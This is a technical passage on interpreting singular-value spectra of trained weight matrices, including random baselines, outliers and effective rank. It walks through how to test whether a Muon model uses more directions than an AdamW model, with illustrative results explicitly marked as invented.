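In a large m by n matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation s, the largest singular value is close to s(√m + √n). Singular values well above this are outliers. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix gives a baseline with the same entry sizes, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change the ratio of its singular values to those of the baseline.

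An outlier shows that the matrix has structure that shuffling destroys, but that structure need not be useful. For example, if a 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix has singular values up to 2, multiplying one row by 10 creates an outlier of about 10. If batch normalization follows the matrix, the normalized outputs don't change. Training can also create harmful outliers. Martin describes "correlation traps", isolated rank-one changes that distort the spectrum and lead to overfitting. The number of outliers also depends on the learning rate. In the SGD experiments, one appeared only when the learning rate was above a threshold.

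### The measurements side by side

| Measurement | Training choices that alter it | Valid comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Raw singular values | Learning rate, weight decay, schedule, run length, normalization and gains | One matrix over time, if its scale affects the output |
| Ratios between singular values | Optimizer, strong weight decay, gains, spectral caps | Spectral shape in matrices of the same dimensions, with gains included |
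| Stable rank | Anything that moves the largest value, especially optimizer and learning rate | How far the top mode dominates, at equal width |
| Effective rank | Optimizer, weight decay, run length | How widely the spectrum spreads, with the same formula and dimensions |
| Heavy-tail exponent | Optimizer, batch size, learning rate | Tail shape at fixed architecture, with the same fitting method and similar cut-offs |
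| Outliers above a random baseline | Learning rate, optimizer, scaling of single rows or columns | Structure beyond each matrix's own shuffled baseline |
| Removal cost | Potentially all of them, through what the network learns | Dependence on modes, with the same data and removal method, similar starting loss and no repair |

### Testing a claim about two models

Suppose someone claims that a Muon model uses more directions than an AdamW model because its effective rank is higher. Their evidence is one 1,024 by 1,024 matrix from each model, with an effective rank of 700 under Muon and 500 under AdamW. We can test this claim in six steps.

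1. Match the architecture and the loss. A gap that remains can't come from differences in width or depth, or from one model simply having a lower loss. The models may still have learned different functions, as the models with matched perplexity but different responses to rare tokens show.

2. Match the learning rate, weight decay, schedule and training length where possible, and report them otherwise. AdamW and Muon usually need different learning rates, so measure each optimizer at several settings that reach the same loss. If AdamW reaches 700 at one of them, the original gap came from the settings.

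3. Divide out size. Effective rank already ignores a common scale, but learned gains need separate treatment: multiply them into the matrix they feed. If two matrices act only as a product, measure the product. A gap that disappears here came from how the network divides the same computation among its weights.

4. Train several seeds of each model. If AdamW's effective rank ranges from 450 to 720 between seeds, a single pair of 500 and 700 is weak evidence. If the two ranges don't overlap, chance is an unlikely explanation.

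5. Compare with the starting weights and with models trained on random data. A random square matrix has an effective rank of about 80 percent of its width, or 824 here, so a high value can mean that training has changed the matrix very little. Random data show how much of the gap the optimizer produces when there is nothing to learn.

6. Remove modes from both models. Rank them by their harm to the layer's output, remove the least harmful first, and count how many each model needs to keep the rise in loss below a fixed limit, such as 0.05.

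With invented results, the last two steps might look like this:

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank at the start | 824 | 824 |
| Effective rank after training on random data | 780 | 815 |
| Effective rank after training on text | 500 | 700 |
| Modes needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.05 | 410 | 400 |

The gap is only 35 with random data, so most of the gap of 200 depends on training on real text. If random data had given values of 520 and 710, a gap of 190, the optimizers alone could have explained nearly all of it.

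The last row contradicts the claim about use, because both models need about 400 modes. The Muon model spreads its weights over more directions but doesn't depend on more of them. If AdamW had needed 250 modes and Muon 400, the claim would hold for this matrix and this limit on the loss. Even then, "because" would be too strong, since showing that the higher effective rank caused the wider dependence would require changing the spectrum while holding the rest of training fixed.
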